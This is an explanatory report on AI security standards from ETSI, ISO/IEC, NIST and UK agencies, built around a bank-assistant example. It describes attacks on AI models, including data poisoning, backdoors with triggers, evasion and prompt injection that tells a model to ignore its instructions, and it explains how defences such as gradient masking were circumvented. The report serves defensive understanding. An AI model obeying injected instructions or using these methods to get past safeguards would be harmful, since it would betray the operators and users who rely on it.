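# Cybersecurity standards for AI from ETSI, ISO and national bodies

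## What AI security standards are and which attacks they address

AI security standards set out how to protect artificial intelligence systems against deliberate attack. They cover the trained model, its training data, and the ordinary software and computers around it. A typical standard lists measures for each phase of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The standards address attacks on AI systems and mostly leave out attacks that use AI, such as scam emails written with a chatbot.

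Standards bodies and national cyber agencies write these documents. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a technical committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 27 (SC 27) handles information security. National cyber agencies, most often the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), publish guidance individually and often jointly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies much of the vocabulary these documents use.

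### How binding each document is

None of these documents is a law. 3GPP's *Writing Good Standards*, a brochure from the partnership that standardises mobile networks, quotes the definition in EU Regulation 1025/2012, under which a standard is a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Companies have reason to follow a standard when a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislator attaches some legal benefit to following it. The documents differ in how many people had to agree to them and in whether they contain requirements that a company could fail to meet.

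At ETSI, a technical report contains only explanation, while a technical specification contains requirements. According to ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports*, technical specifications are reserved for cases where speed matters, since the committee that drafts one can approve it alone. National standards organisations must approve a European Standard (EN) in a vote weighted by country, and they then adopt it as a national standard. An EN becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission requests it in support of an EU law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet that law.

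An ISO/IEC International Standard can offer advice rather than set strict requirements. ISO's International Standards include guideline standards and codes of practice, as well as test methods and management systems. For example, ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published in October, is an International Standard that offers information and advice on threats to AI systems.

| Document | Who approves it | Requirements? | Example |
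|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI group report or group specification | An ETSI industry specification group | Only in a specification | ETSI's early AI security reports |
| ETSI technical report | The committee that drafted it | No | TR 104 128, a guide to EN 304 223 |
| ETSI technical specification | The committee that drafted it | Yes | TS 104 216, on assessing conformity with EN 304 223 |
| European Standard | National standards organisations, by weighted vote | Yes | EN 304 223 |
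| ISO/IEC International Standard | National bodies that belong to ISO and IEC | Sometimes | ISO/IEC 27090 |
| Voluntary code of practice | The government that issues it | Only for those who sign up to it | The UK code from which EN 304 223 grew |
| Agency guidance | The agencies that issue it | No | The 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* |

In a standard, the verb determines how binding a sentence is. Under ETSI's drafting rules (ETSI, 2026), "shall" marks a requirement "strictly to be followed in order to conform to the standard", "should" marks a course that is preferred but not required, and "may" gives permission. ETSI bars "must" except in quotations, and keeps "shall" out of technical reports so that readers don't mistake an explanation for an obligation.

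ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out the minimum that ETSI expects of every system in scope. Its numbered provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and *should* use independent testers for this. The organisation that runs the system *shall* log what the system and its users do, and *should* analyse the logs. A company that keeps logs but never analyses them can therefore still claim conformity on logging. Some requirements are also qualified. Developers shall provide security patches "where possible" and give confidential models "proportionate protections", which leaves a good deal to the company's own judgement.

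### An example: a bank's customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. It buys a large language model, a program that produces a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model's maker trained it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions fitted that text well.

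The bank then trains the model a little further on several years of its own customer chats, a step known as fine-tuning. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation, and connects the model to a store of documents so it can look up current interest rates. A small separate model reads each incoming message first and passes suspected fraud to human staff. The bank launches the assistant, updates it for a few years, and eventually replaces it.

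ETSI calls the maker of the model a Developer and the bank a System Operator. The bank is also a Developer because it adapted the model, and whoever controls the chat records is a Data Custodian.

### Where each attack enters

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants malicious material in a model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. An attacker could do this to the bank's assistant through the web pages from which the model's maker gathered text, or through the bank's own chat records, since anyone with an account can open a chat. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish poisoning that worsens a model's performance generally, which routine performance measurements usually reveal, from poisoning that changes its behaviour only on chosen inputs, which is much harder to defend against. They treat tampering with the model itself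 as a separate attack, called model poisoning, which is also a risk for a bank that downloads a model from a supplier it knows little about.

Once the assistant is live, attackers can target it through its inputs. *Evasion* means crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. For example, a fraudster might word a message so that the bank's screening model classifies it as a routine enquiry, even though a human reader would immediately recognise it as fraud.

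*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it acts against the intent of its operator or user. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text is in other content the model reads, such as a web page or a letter that a customer uploads. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The bank's system prompt, the customer's question and the uploaded letter all reach the model as a single sequence of text. Prompt injection can do more harm when the assistant is an AI agent, which plans steps and uses software tools with little human intervention.

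Other attackers try to extract information from the model. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. If the bank fine-tuned its assistant only on chats with customers who had fallen behind on their loans, an attacker who learns that a person's chat was in the set also learns that the person had fallen behind on a loan. In *model inversion*, the attacker studies the model's outputs to infer sensitive information about the training data, such as what customers of a certain kind tend to disclose. ETSI defines model inversion in this broad way, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use the term for reconstructing a typical member of a category and have separate names for recovering individual records.

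The model is itself worth stealing, and attackers can do this in two ways. In *model extraction*, the attacker queries the model many times and uses the answers to copy its abilities or work out its parameters. The copy need not be exact to be useful. In *weight theft*, the attacker takes the parameter file itself, by breaking into a server or bribing someone with access to it. The maker holds this file, and if the bank runs the model on its own machines instead of reaching it over the internet, the file can be stolen from the bank too. Either kind of theft can also lead to other attacks, because the attacker can study the copy in private to prepare them.

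After a system is retired, an old copy of the fine-tuned model on a forgotten disk still holds traces of the customer chats, and a thief can query it without being monitored. ETSI therefore requires a Developer or System Operator that decommissions a system to involve the Data Custodian and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details.

### A common vocabulary: NIST AI 100-2

The names above come largely from NIST AI 100-2, a report by Vassilev and colleagues last updated in March 2025. Its six authors worked at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. The report is meant to give other standards a shared set of terms for a research literature that, by their count, ran to more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. It is voluntary guidance.

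The paper first separates predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts (the bank's fraud screen), from generative AI, which produces text or images (the assistant). It then classifies attacks by the lifecycle stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. That knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the replies.

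They adapt the traditional categories of computer security to classify attackers' goals. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it perform wrongly, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information from it. For generative AI they add misuse, in which someone gets around the limits the owner placed on the model's output. "Privacy" is an odd label in places because it covers the secrecy of the model as well as the privacy of people in its training data. Model extraction therefore counts as a privacy attack even when it harms only a company.

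| Attack | Phase in the bank's system | What the attacker needs | Goal in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training and fine-tuning | Influence over some of the training data | Availability or integrity |
| Evasion | Live use | Control of an input | Integrity |
| Direct prompt injection | Live use | Access to the chat | Any of the four |
| Indirect prompt injection | Live use | Control of a document or page that the model reads | Availability, integrity or privacy |
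| Membership inference | Live use | Usually only access to the model's answers | Privacy |
| Model inversion | Live use | Usually only access to the model's answers | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Live use | Usually only access to the model's answers | Privacy |
| Weight theft | Any time a copy exists | Access to the stored file | No entry of its own |

The taxonomy has no entry for weight theft because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave break-ins on the surrounding computers to older cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is sensible for researchers, but a company that used the taxonomy as its complete list of threats would miss weight theft.

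Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, so two documents can refer to the same class even if their wording differs. The identifiers need some care, because the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins. EN 304 223 still lists the 2023 edition of the report in its references, although it came out nine months after the current edition.

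NIST's next step is a set of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including assistants built on language models. The project draws on the 2025 taxonomy. In October 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order required US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so searching its website now requires both terms.

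### What ordinary security covers, and what a learned model adds

Much of the work of protecting the assistant is ordinary IT security. The bank decides who may log in to which server, patches its operating systems and databases, and keeps logs so that it can reconstruct a break-in. EN 304 223 includes requirements for access control, patching and logging that would need little change for a payroll system. These measures are the main defence against weight theft, because a thief can steal a file of model parameters in the same way as any other file.

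They do much less against the other attacks in the table. Access control keeps strangers out, but several of these attacks require only the access that the bank's ordinary customers already have. In the logs, a membership inference attack may look like a curious person asking many questions. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* accordingly treats attacks on the learning algorithms and the workflows around them as an addition to "traditional" attacks.

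Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote, such as a rule that a transfer above a certain sum needs a second signature, and a reviewer can find and read those rules. The bank's assistant instead learned how to answer questions from its training data, and what it learned exists only as a pattern across billions of numbers. Anyone who can influence that data can therefore influence the assistant's behaviour without touching the bank's network or writing any of its code.

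Repair is harder for the same reason. When a programmer finds a fault in a payment system, they can usually correct the faulty lines and release a patch. If the assistant gives dangerous advice whenever a certain product comes up, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter, or limit what the model can access. Retraining may change other answers that used to be right, and a filter catches only what its designer foresaw. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing. It also requires contingency plans for when no update is possible.

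ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to record where they got public training data and how they obtained it, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against their own datasets. These records make clean-up feasible but don't prevent the attack.

Most defences for AI systems are in use because they have seemed to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and some theoretical results limit what popular defences could ever achieve. ETSI acknowledges in its provision on monitoring that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation has applied its controls. Someone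 at the bank has to decide whether to accept this residual risk.

### The shared starting point of 2023

Several of the later documents build on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC and CISA published in November 2023, less than four weeks after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the guidelines. They came from 18 countries, and *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (Claire W, 2023) lists agencies from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia among them.

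The guidelines cover secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. They are mainly for providers of AI systems, including those who build on another company's model, as the bank does. People further down the supply chain can rarely see enough of a model to judge its risks, so under the guidelines the provider should take responsibility for security, make the safest setting the default, and warn users about any risks it cannot fix. The guidelines have no numbered provisions, and an auditor would struggle to fail anyone against them. The NCSC describes its earlier *Machine learning principles*, which underpin the guidelines, as also being neither a checklist nor a framework for grading a system.

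ETSI cites the 2023 guidelines under seven of the thirteen principles in the European Standard, EN 304 223, and copied some headings almost word for word. "Document your data, models and prompts", for example, became "Document data, models and prompts". ETSI also turned the advice to warn users about unresolved risks into a requirement that Developers tell System Operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and that System Operators pass the information on to End-users. The standard treats the end of a system's life as a separate phase, whereas the guidelines mention decommissioning only briefly, in a paragraph about technical debt.

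## ETSI's first reports and its move to a technical committee

ETSI had been working on AI security for four years when the NCSC and CISA published their 2023 guidelines. In October 2019 it announced an Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence, or ISG SAI. ETSI (2019) listed BT, Cadzow Communications, Huawei, Telefónica and the NCSC as founding members. In January 2020 the group appointed Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair and two vice chairs, one from the NCSC and one from Huawei (ETSI, 2020).

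The group worked on protecting AI systems from attack, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI to improve ordinary security. It began with vocabulary because ETSI believed there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI". Its first tasks were to write a threat ontology (a structured vocabulary of threats), a problem statement, and a report on where training data comes from.

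The group's documents did not have the standing of a European Standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) carries a disclaimer that the document gives the views of the members who took part, not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

### What the early reports covered

In the problem statement, the group divided a machine learning system's life cycle into eight stages, from acquiring data to upgrading the model, and looked for risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability at each. Scott Cadzow, who now chairs ETSI's work on AI security, condensed the result into a table in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (2025). While developers gather and clean data, the risk is to integrity, since someone may tamper with the data. Training and live use carry all three risks. Designing the model and building the software raise only generic issues. The list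 has no stage for retiring a system, which EN 304 223 later added.

The group named four kinds of attack: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a particular pattern in the input, called a trigger. Reverse engineering covers stealing the model and extracting its training data.

Real attacks on AI systems were hard to find in 2020. Four of the report's six real-world cases involve AI that imitates people through faked video, handwriting, voices or conversation. The other two involve ad blockers and disguised malware. In its *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023*, ETSI still called real-world examples "less common" and the practical understanding of such attacks limited. The group responded with a framework for joint demonstrations, in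 which several organisations could try out an attack or a defence.

Its other reports each took one part of the problem:

- **Data supply chain.** Developers often cannot get suitable training data and settle for something worse. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) grew out of a plan to survey how they obtain data and what standards would keep shared data intact.
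- **Threat ontology.** The group set out to define AI threats in terms that several industries could share, with AI in the role of target, attacker or defender.
- **Hardware.** After a report on the role of hardware, the group described a security framework in 2023 for the computing platform that an AI system runs on. The aim was to protect models and data both in storage and in use, which makes it relevant to weight theft.
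- **Explicability.** This 2023 report gives designers steps for showing how a system reaches its decisions and for opening it to examination. ETSI's example is a recruitment tool that filters candidates by a personal characteristic, so the report has more to do with fairness than with attackers.
- **Security testing.** The group drafted this report but had not published it by the end of 2023. It came out as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) and adapts methods from software testing. One is fuzzing, which bombards a program with random or altered inputs. Another is differential testing, which gives several models the same input and looks for disagreement.

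### The mitigation strategy report

The most useful of the early documents is the mitigation strategy report, GR SAI 005, which surveys defences for deep learning (ETSI, 2021). It sorts them by the attack they address and by whether they change the model. "Model enhancement" defences alter the model's parameters, its structure or the way it learns, while "model-agnostic" defences work on its inputs or outputs without changing it.

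| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Vet the training data, remove suspect records, limit extreme updates during training | Combine the outputs of several models |
| Backdoor | Remove records that contain triggers, prune and retrain the model | Screen inputs for triggers, test the model for a backdoor |
| Evasion | Train on adversarial examples, alter the training data | Detect or clean manipulated inputs, combine several models |
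| Model stealing | Embed a watermark that proves ownership | Limit queries, spot suspicious ones, blur the outputs, fingerprint the model |
| Data extraction | Add noise during training, disguise the training data | Limit queries, blur the confidence scores |

The division matters to anyone who runs a model that somebody else made. The bank in the earlier example could retrain its own small fraud-screening model, but if it reaches its language model over the internet, it may be able to use only the defences in the right-hand column. ETSI writes that "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible" where nobody can update a deployed model, but it appears to mean "model-agnostic" mitigations.

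ETSI acknowledged that some defences, such as *gradient masking*, had already failed. An attacker who knows a model's internals can compute its gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would shift the output, and use it to adjust the input until the model gives a wrong answer. Gradient masking inserts operations that have no usable gradient, or adds randomness so that the gradient keeps changing. Attackers learned to approximate the missing gradient and to average over the random ones, so ETSI rated the method much less effective.

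Two other defences against evasion worked little better. In *defensive distillation*, developers train a second model on the probabilities a first model outputs, instead of on plain labels. It is less effective against attackers who know about it and adapt. MagNet is designed to detect manipulated inputs and move the ones it misses closer to normal data. It was weak against one well-known family of attacks and needed a lot of computing power.

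The earliest method against poisoning, "reject on negative impact", trains the model with and without each record and discards the records that make it worse. This retraining is slow, and later methods outperform it. One of them, TRIM, gave much better results but works only for linear regression, so it cannot be used on neural networks.

Watermarks can help an owner prove that a stolen model is theirs, but they don't prevent the theft, and if the thief keeps the copy private, the owner may never find out. PRADA, a system that detects queries meant to copy a model, caught every earlier extraction attack without a false alarm, but an attacker can still evade it by making the queries look like ordinary traffic.

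Most of these failures happened because researchers had tested a defence against existing attacks, and an attacker then designed a new attack with that defence in mind. ETSI argued that a breakable defence can still be good enough for some uses, since adapting an attack takes effort and fewer people will try. That is reasonable for a low-value target, but much less so for a bank, whose attackers stand to gain enough to justify the effort.

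ETSI viewed *adversarial training* more favourably. In this method, developers generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. When the method of generating the examples was strong, the models resisted even adaptive attacks fairly well. However, training takes longer, and ETSI warned that the protection is not enough for some applications.

Some defences guarantee mathematically that no change to an input below a given size will alter the model's answer. In 2021, exact methods of checking this worked only on small networks, while approximate ones could handle networks of practical size. The guarantee also depends on how one measures the size of a change, and ETSI noted that the usual measures match human perception poorly. An attacker may therefore make a change that is large by the chosen measure but that a person would still overlook.

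The report also has one short paragraph on weight theft, in which ETSI recommended secure hardware and encrypted parameters. The rest of its discussion of model stealing is mainly about attackers who copy a model through queries.

### From specification group to technical committee

ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence, TC SAI, held its first meeting on 4 December 2023. According to ETSI (2023), members elected Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items, some inherited from the specification group. A flyer from ETSI (2026) lists Tieyan Li, who was a vice chair of the specification group in 2020, as a vice chair of the committee.

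ETSI said it made the change because of European law. A technical committee can contribute directly when the European Commission requests standards in support of a law. ETSI had in mind the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (which covers products with digital elements) and NIS2 (a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations). A committee can also produce European Standards, which a specification group cannot.

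Cadzow told a workshop in May 2025 that nobody had invited ETSI to address the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act, although he maintained that ETSI's output was still relevant to the law. The committee had published its baseline as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and ETSI adopted the European Standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, two years after the committee's first meeting.

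Meanwhile the committee was reissuing the old reports under new numbers. Group report numbers begin with GR, as in GR SAI 005, while the committee uses TR for technical reports and TS for technical specifications.

| Subject | ISG SAI number | TC SAI number | Date of TC SAI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001 | TS 104 050 | March 2025 |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002 | TR 104 048 | January 2025 |
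| Problem statement | GR SAI 004 | TR 104 221 | January 2025 |
| Mitigation strategies | GR SAI 005 | TR 104 222 | July 2024 |
| Explicability | GR SAI 007 | TS 104 224 | By May 2025 |
| Computing platform | GR SAI 009 | TS 104 033 | By June 2026 |
| Deepfakes | GR SAI 011 | TR 104 062 | July 2024 |
| Joint demonstrations | GR SAI 013 | TR 104 067 | April 2024 |
| Security testing | Unpublished draft | TR 104 066 | July 2024 |

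The committee renumbered the threat ontology, the explicability report and the computing platform framework, and changed them from reports to technical specifications. It also extended the original text of the threat ontology in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025).

### What language models overtook

The committee changed the mitigation report much less. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has the same table of attacks and defences as the 2021 edition, and its newest references date from 2021. It also repeats the mistake about model-enhancement mitigations. The five attacks in the table do not include prompt injection, although companies were already building products on language models by July 2024.

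Many of the defences suit classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. For example, ETSI suggested measuring a model's accuracy separately for each class to catch targeted poisoning. This would work for the bank's fraud screen, which has a handful of classes, but an assistant that writes free text has no fixed classes to measure. Researchers had also tested many of the defences on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

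The treatment of evasion has become dated in a similar way. ETSI described an adversarial example as an input that people can hardly tell from a normal one, and several defences try to detect or smooth out these small disturbances. But a prompt injection can be a plain sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions. It has no such disturbance to remove, so filtering has to depend on what the sentence means.

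Because the early documents were reports, they also contained no requirements for a buyer or auditor to check. ETSI cautioned that most of the defences in its mitigation report came from academic work and relied on assumptions that might not hold in practice. A developer could read the whole report and still not know which defences a responsible company ought to have.

EN 304 223 fills that gap but draws little directly on the early reports. Its 25 references include documents from NIST, the NCSC, Google and OpenAI, but none of the specification group's reports. The only ETSI documents it cites are the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and TS 104 216, on assessing conformity. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software.

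The older work has lasted better as a way of organising the subject. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) mapped defensive techniques onto ETSI's machine learning lifecycle in a white paper on defending AI systems. The older work's attention to data sources also remains relevant. One poisoning defence in the 2021 report groups records by origin, on the reasoning that if one record from a source is poisoned, others from it probably are too. This defence works only if developers know where their data came from, and the records that EN 304 223 requires for public training data would supply some of that information.

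### The committee's work by 2026

By May 2025 the committee had published 16 documents. Besides the reissues, they included reports on tracing where models come from, AI in telecoms networks and how ETSI's work matches the AI Act. ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence; Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2025) applies an existing list of general security controls to AI. The committee also keeps a directory of organisations active in AI security and updates it at every meeting.

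Two specifications on incident reporting followed in March 2026. Cadzow had presented the project as a common way to describe and score AI incidents, compatible with existing formats for exchanging such information. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out the overall framework, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) covers the "common container" for the reports. Comparable reports could ease the shortage of real cases that had troubled the specification group, if companies file them.

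The committee's main document on generative AI is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*, published in January 2026. ETSI announced it as an application of EN 304 223's principles to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Most of these are harms that people cause with a model, and only confidentiality clearly overlaps with attacks on the model itself.

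In 2025 Cadzow also listed proposals for a specification that would turn the committee's privacy report into requirements and for a report on keeping AI systems functionally safe. In June 2026 the newest publications on ETSI's *TC SAI* page were the computing platform specification, the two parts on incident reporting and the generative AI report. No title on that page or in Cadzow's lists mentions AI agents.

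## The UK code of practice and the European Standard EN 304 223

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted the voluntary code of practice that became EN 304 223, basing it on the NCSC and CISA's 2023 guidelines. DSIT published the draft for comment in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, and intended from the start to give the code to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. Three more versions of the text followed within nineteen months.

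| Version | Date | Form | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft code | 15 May 2024 | Proposal, open for comment until 9 August | 12 principles, 73 provisions |
| UK code of practice | 31 January 2025 | Voluntary code | 13 principles, 72 provisions |
| TS 104 223 | April 2025 | ETSI technical specification | Same provisions, new numbering |
| EN 304 223 | Adopted 8 December 2025 | European Standard | Same provisions, outside documents now optional reading |

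ETSI changed little in the provisions but reclassified the references. In the technical specification, it had listed 21 outside documents as normative references, which a reader needs in order to apply the text. They included a superseded NIST draft, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and a software toolkit from Nvidia, and it is hard to see how a company could have conformed to all of those. In the European Standard, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative references, which a company can ignore and still conform.

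### Why the government wanted a code

DSIT drew on several studies it had commissioned. In a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. 39% said they did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their products, and 33% did not know. The UK government concluded that many buyers did not know what to ask for. It hoped that buyers could learn this from a code, and that the code would give developers a reason to compete on security.

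A risk assessment found 22 examples of attacks on AI, only a few of which had happened outside research. A literature review by Mindgard, a security company, found 45 separate recommendations across 67 publications, but developers had no agreed minimum to work from.

### The consultation and techUK's objections

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, just over half had their headquarters in the UK and about a quarter in North America. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Support for including each of the 12 draft principles ranged from 83%, for securing the supply chain, to 90%, for raising staff awareness.

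These figures show broad agreement on the topics but are weaker evidence of support for the wording. About 96 respondents backed the principle on staff awareness, and 58 of them also commented on its text. Respondents were more divided on whether the draft gave enough detail to improve security: 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. The government called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half, and even these respondents most often asked for more detail.

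techUK, a trade association with over 1,000 member companies, was more sceptical in its reply, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). The reply broadly supports the principles, but reports that most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage use of existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, and to add controls for AI where those standards fell short.

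techUK also called the draft "not mature enough for an international standard". It thought the text had too little practical detail for a standard and too many requirements for a code of practice, which in its view should only recommend. Members complained that the draft had almost nothing in common with a separate code for software vendors, although AI systems are software and many companies would have to use both. One member doubted that the US or China would accept a standard from a European body.

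The UK government replied to such objections that it was also taking part in other standards bodies. It said it had chosen ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. In the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), DSIT argued that AI needs its own code because of risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It told readers to treat this code as an addendum to the one for software.

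techUK did not say how many members contributed, so its majority can't be weighed against the government's 80%. It was right about the overlap, since many of the provisions would suit any software. But existing standards had been available for years when nearly half of the surveyed businesses had no security practices for AI. That weakens the case for relying on those standards alone, although it doesn't show that a new code would do better.

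### What changed between the draft and the final text

DSIT rewrote many of the provisions after the consultation. The table compares the 2024 draft with the wording in the European Standard.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing staff training | Shall, at least every six months | Shall, "regularly" |
| Safeguards around a model's outputs | Shall provide them through non-AI components | Should enable human oversight |
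| Restoring a known good state | Shall be able to do so | Should be able to do so |
| Red teaming | Should be part of evaluations | Not mentioned |
| Logging | Should log all inputs and outputs | Shall log system and user actions |
| Controls on the risks identified | Should seek to apply them | Shall apply them |
| Resistance to attack | No general provision | Shall design systems to withstand attacks |
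| End of life | No principle | Shall securely delete applicable data |

Overall, the text became firmer, with "shall" appearing in 49 of 72 provisions in the final version, up from 43 of 73 in the draft. It also became less specific. The UK government removed all fixed time periods to avoid making the provisions "overly prescriptive". It also cut the provision on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, after some respondents found the testing requirements too detailed. The government noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

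The biggest loss was in Principle 4, where the draft had required Developers and System Operators to put effective safeguards around a model's outputs "through non-AI components and processes". One kind is a deterministic safeguard, a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. If the bank let its assistant make transfers, for example, its payment software could refuse any transfer above £100.

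DSIT replaced this requirement with a recommendation to enable human oversight. It explained that some respondents had misunderstood the principle and others had found it too burdensome. The replacement is weaker, both because it is only a recommendation and because human reviewers can overlook a bad output, especially when an assistant produces thousands of outputs a day. Provision 5.1.2-6 keeps part of the original idea by limiting what an AI system may do on other systems.

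### How the standard is organised

ETSI divides the European Standard into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The phases contain 13 principles, with 72 provisions numbered by phase and principle. Provision 5.1.3-2, for example, is the second provision under Principle 3, in the design phase. Most principles begin with a line naming the roles they mainly apply to. In the table, "all three" means Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians.

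| Phase | Principle | Main roles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | All three | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Designing for security | Developers, System Operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risk management | Developers, System Operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Developers, System Operators | 1 | 4 |
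| Development | 5. Protecting assets | All three | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Developers, System Operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | All three | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | Developers, System Operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with End-users | None stated | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | Developers, System Operators | 2 | 2 |
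| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Developers, System Operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | Developers, System Operators | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **49** | **23** |

During the consultation, DSIT renamed the third role from "Data Controller" to "Data Custodian" because respondents objected that "Data Controller" already has a meaning in data protection law. It also widened the definition of a Developer to include anyone who adapts a model, which is why the bank counts as one.

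To find its duties, a company has to read a principle's provisions as well as its list of roles. Principle 2 lists only Developers and System Operators, yet its provision 5.1.2-5 requires Data Custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Principle 10 has no list of roles, but its provisions name who has to act.

Two further groups have few duties or none. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system. One provision requires them to protect sensitive data, which makes sense for the bank's staff but would be hard to enforce against its customers. ETSI defines Affected Entities as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which presumably means indirectly affected. The UK code used the same wording.

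The scope covers any AI model or system, including generative AI, and excludes only systems that academics build purely for research and will never deploy. ETSI notes that some provisions for Developers apply less to open-source models.

### What a company can leave out

The recommendations are concentrated in the principles about checking whether a system is secure in practice. Principles 4, 9 and 12, on human oversight, testing and monitoring, contain 11 of the 23 recommendations but only 4 of the 49 requirements.

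The standard does not require a company to use independent testers, analyse its logs, run new security tests after a major update, or check whether outputs let users reconstruct training data. The company must write and test a recovery plan, but the standard only recommends that it be able to restore a known good state.

Four provisions contain both *shall* and *should*, and the difference is important in one of them. Under provision 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators *shall* analyse threats and manage risks, but their threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) only *should* address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A company could therefore analyse only ordinary hacking and still claim to meet this provision of an AI security standard.

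DSIT explained a few of these choices. For example, it recommended, rather than required, that Developers share their documentation with System Operators because some Developers might find this complicated. Log analysis was already a recommendation in the draft. The final code added the recommendation to check outputs for training data.

### Eight provisions applied to the bank

Each provision in the table contains a requirement. The third column gives the record the bank would probably keep, since ETSI does not always ask for one.

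| Provision | Who acts | Likely record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-1: assess the need for an AI system | The bank | A document on the business need, the risks and how to reduce them | Whether the bank wrote it before deciding to go ahead |
| 5.1.2-5: match the use to the data | The Data Custodian for the chat records | Approval to fine-tune on customer chats | Whether the live assistant matches the approved use |
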